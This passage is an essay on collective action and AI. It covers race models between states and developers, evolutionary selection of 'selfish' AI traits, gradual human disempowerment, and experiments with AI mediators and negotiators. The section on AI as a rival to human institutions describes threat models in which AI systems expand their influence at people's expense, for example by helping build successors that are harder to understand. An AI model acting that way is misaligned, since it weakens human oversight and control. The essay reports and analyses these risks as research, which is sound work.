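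Agreement is even harder when nobody knows where the threshold for disaster lies, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, and we may not know where it lies for AI. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) offers a more hopeful result. In its mathematical model, players can pay to find out how risky their situation is and then adjust what they give. When checking is cheap, these players do well and cooperation rises. The model doesn't solve the threshold problem, because its players are uncertain about how likely a loss is, not about how much they must give to prevent it. But the result supports spending money on tests and outside reviews of AI models.

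### A few developers

The companies that build the most capable AI are few enough to meet in one room, unlike ten thousand fishers, and most of them are in two countries. The agreements on ozone, nuclear weapons and smallpox also depended on a few powerful countries.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two leading states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Each state has a threshold of catastrophic risk above which pausing is in its own interest, and the threshold depends on how far ahead or behind the state is. If the risk is above both thresholds, both states pause without having to trust each other. If it is below both, they race, even when they know the race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's victory more. The outcome therefore depends on how dangerous each government believes the race to be, which evidence and argument can change.

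Having few players does not guarantee cooperation, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race between two players who choose safe or unsafe development in every round. Each gets 1 point if both choose safe and 2 if both choose unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe player gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Over a full race, two players who always choose safe expect 59 points each. Two who always choose unsafe expect 68 × (1 − p), where p is the highest risk of disaster that their choices can build up. Safe development is better for both once p exceeds 13 per cent, yet unsafe development still earns more points in every round. Falling behind drove players towards the unsafe choice, which is a bad sign for close races, where someone is always slightly behind.

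MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the size of the gains could encourage cooperation. A guaranteed 20 per cent of a world economy ten times as large as today's would be worth twice today's economy, so a government that understood this might prefer a safe share to gambling to get everything. The argument is weaker for leaders who care more about being ahead of a rival than about being rich.

Everyone outside the agreement also has reason to worry. In 1772, Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to divide Poland. A deal among a few AI developers could likewise be parochial cooperation, protecting their lead while the rest of the world depended on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can desert. A ruler with automated forces would not need them. They recommend keeping data centres and the chip supply spread across democratic countries,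 and keeping access to the best AI open to many. This would reduce the danger of domination but increase the number of parties who have to agree on any limit.

### AI as a rival to human institutions

Unlike cavalry and CFCs, AI systems could themselves negotiate, vote or run companies. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applies evolutionary theory to AI. Developers produce many versions, copy the features of those that do well and drop the others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) summarises the concern that this process will favour "selfish" traits, meaning any that expand AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends it. For example, an AI might help its developers build successors that are more capable but harder to understand.

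MacAskill and Moorhouse expect selection to work partly in the opposite direction, because customers prefer honest and reliable systems. That is plausible when a bad system harms the customer who uses it. When it harms other people, the customer has little reason to avoid it, just as an individual farmer has little reason to pay into the canal fund.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't require AI to be selfish. People influence economies and governments by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. For more than a century, about 60 per cent of American national income has gone to workers, and consumers, who are mostly workers, account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI does the work, companies no longer need employees, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens.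 Companies and governments that keep people in charge lose ground to those that hand control to AI.

A good deal of historical evidence suggests that people gain when those in power need them. Rome's plebeians, English workers after the plague and Prussian commoners all gained when soldiers or labour were scarce. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the pressure behind many past reforms would weaken just as people needed new ones.

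The change may not be smooth enough to go unchallenged. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Mass unemployment among educated people would also raise two of the three pressures in Goldstone's index of political stress, popular hardship and competition for elite posts. People might revolt, or vote for drastic limits on AI, while companies and armies still needed them.

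### AI as a helper in reaching agreement

AI could also make agreements easier to reach. Economists have speculated about a "Coasean singularity", named after Ronald Coase, who studied how the difficulty of bargaining stops people from making deals that would benefit them all. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) explains the idea that AI agents could make bargaining easy enough to allow tailor-made agreements everywhere. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI negotiators could examine both sides' secrets, report only the deal and forget the rest. Hendrycks notes that AI forecasts might also reduce conflict, since rivals who agree on who would win have less reason to fight.

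Public consultation is one area where AI could save a lot of time. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that reforming the American system for allocating donated kidneys took 20 years, although doctors and patients widely praised the result. They examine the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that some of them helped to build. Members of a small group write down their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then write criticisms, and the system revises the statement.

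The whole procedure took about 15 minutes per question. The AI wrote its statements in seconds, whereas human mediators needed several minutes, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's version. Groups were also less divided afterwards. But agreeing on a statement requires no sacrifice, unlike giving up a kidney or a fishing ground. Drafting is also a small part of a 20-year reform, as *Habermolt* (2026) implies by identifying participants' attention as the remaining limit. Its solution is AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf.

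People may not want AI to act for them, even when it could help. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 participants trade coloured chips in groups of three. Participants knew only what the chips were worth to themselves. Each played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move itself. In an earlier study, groups without AI had captured 54 per cent of the possible gains. Access to a delegate added about 8 percentage points, the coach about 3 and the advisor less than 1, though the delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Yet 44 per cent of participants said they would choose the advisor next time, and only 19 per cent the delegate. When players could change the AI's proposals, they often replaced them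 with cautious, even-looking swaps that left gains unclaimed.

Angry disputes are a harder test. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 Americans to play an online seller in a quarrel with an AI buyer over a basketball shirt.

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

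These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The AI did calm the sellers, whose messages showed less anger, fear and sadness after it spoke. It also proposed a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, against 7 per cent for the human mediators. Those mediators were untrained, and professionals might have done much better. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a smaller experiment on preparing people to negotiate, in which trust in the mediator rose by about the same amount with an AI (20 people) as with a human (18).

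Negotiations between AI agents can go wrong in ways people might not notice. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that some agents sold goods below cost, paid more than the retail price or got stuck in endless bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, while people made concessions because they cared about fairness. Total gains can look similar even when the agents aren't following the norms of the people they represent. The models in these experiments are already old, and newer ones probably bargain better.

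Better bargaining would not solve the free-rider problem. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm saves the wages, but much of the harm falls on other firms, whose customers have less to spend. Even if every worker had an AI agent that bargained for free, each firm would still gain by automating, whatever the others did. The paper concludes that something has to change each firm's incentive directly, as the fine did for the farmers on the canal.

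AI might make such fines easier to enforce by helping to find free-riders. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it could check whether countries were keeping a treaty, for example on biological weapons, without revealing their other secrets. They also warn that a government could use the same kind of surveillance to find its critics.
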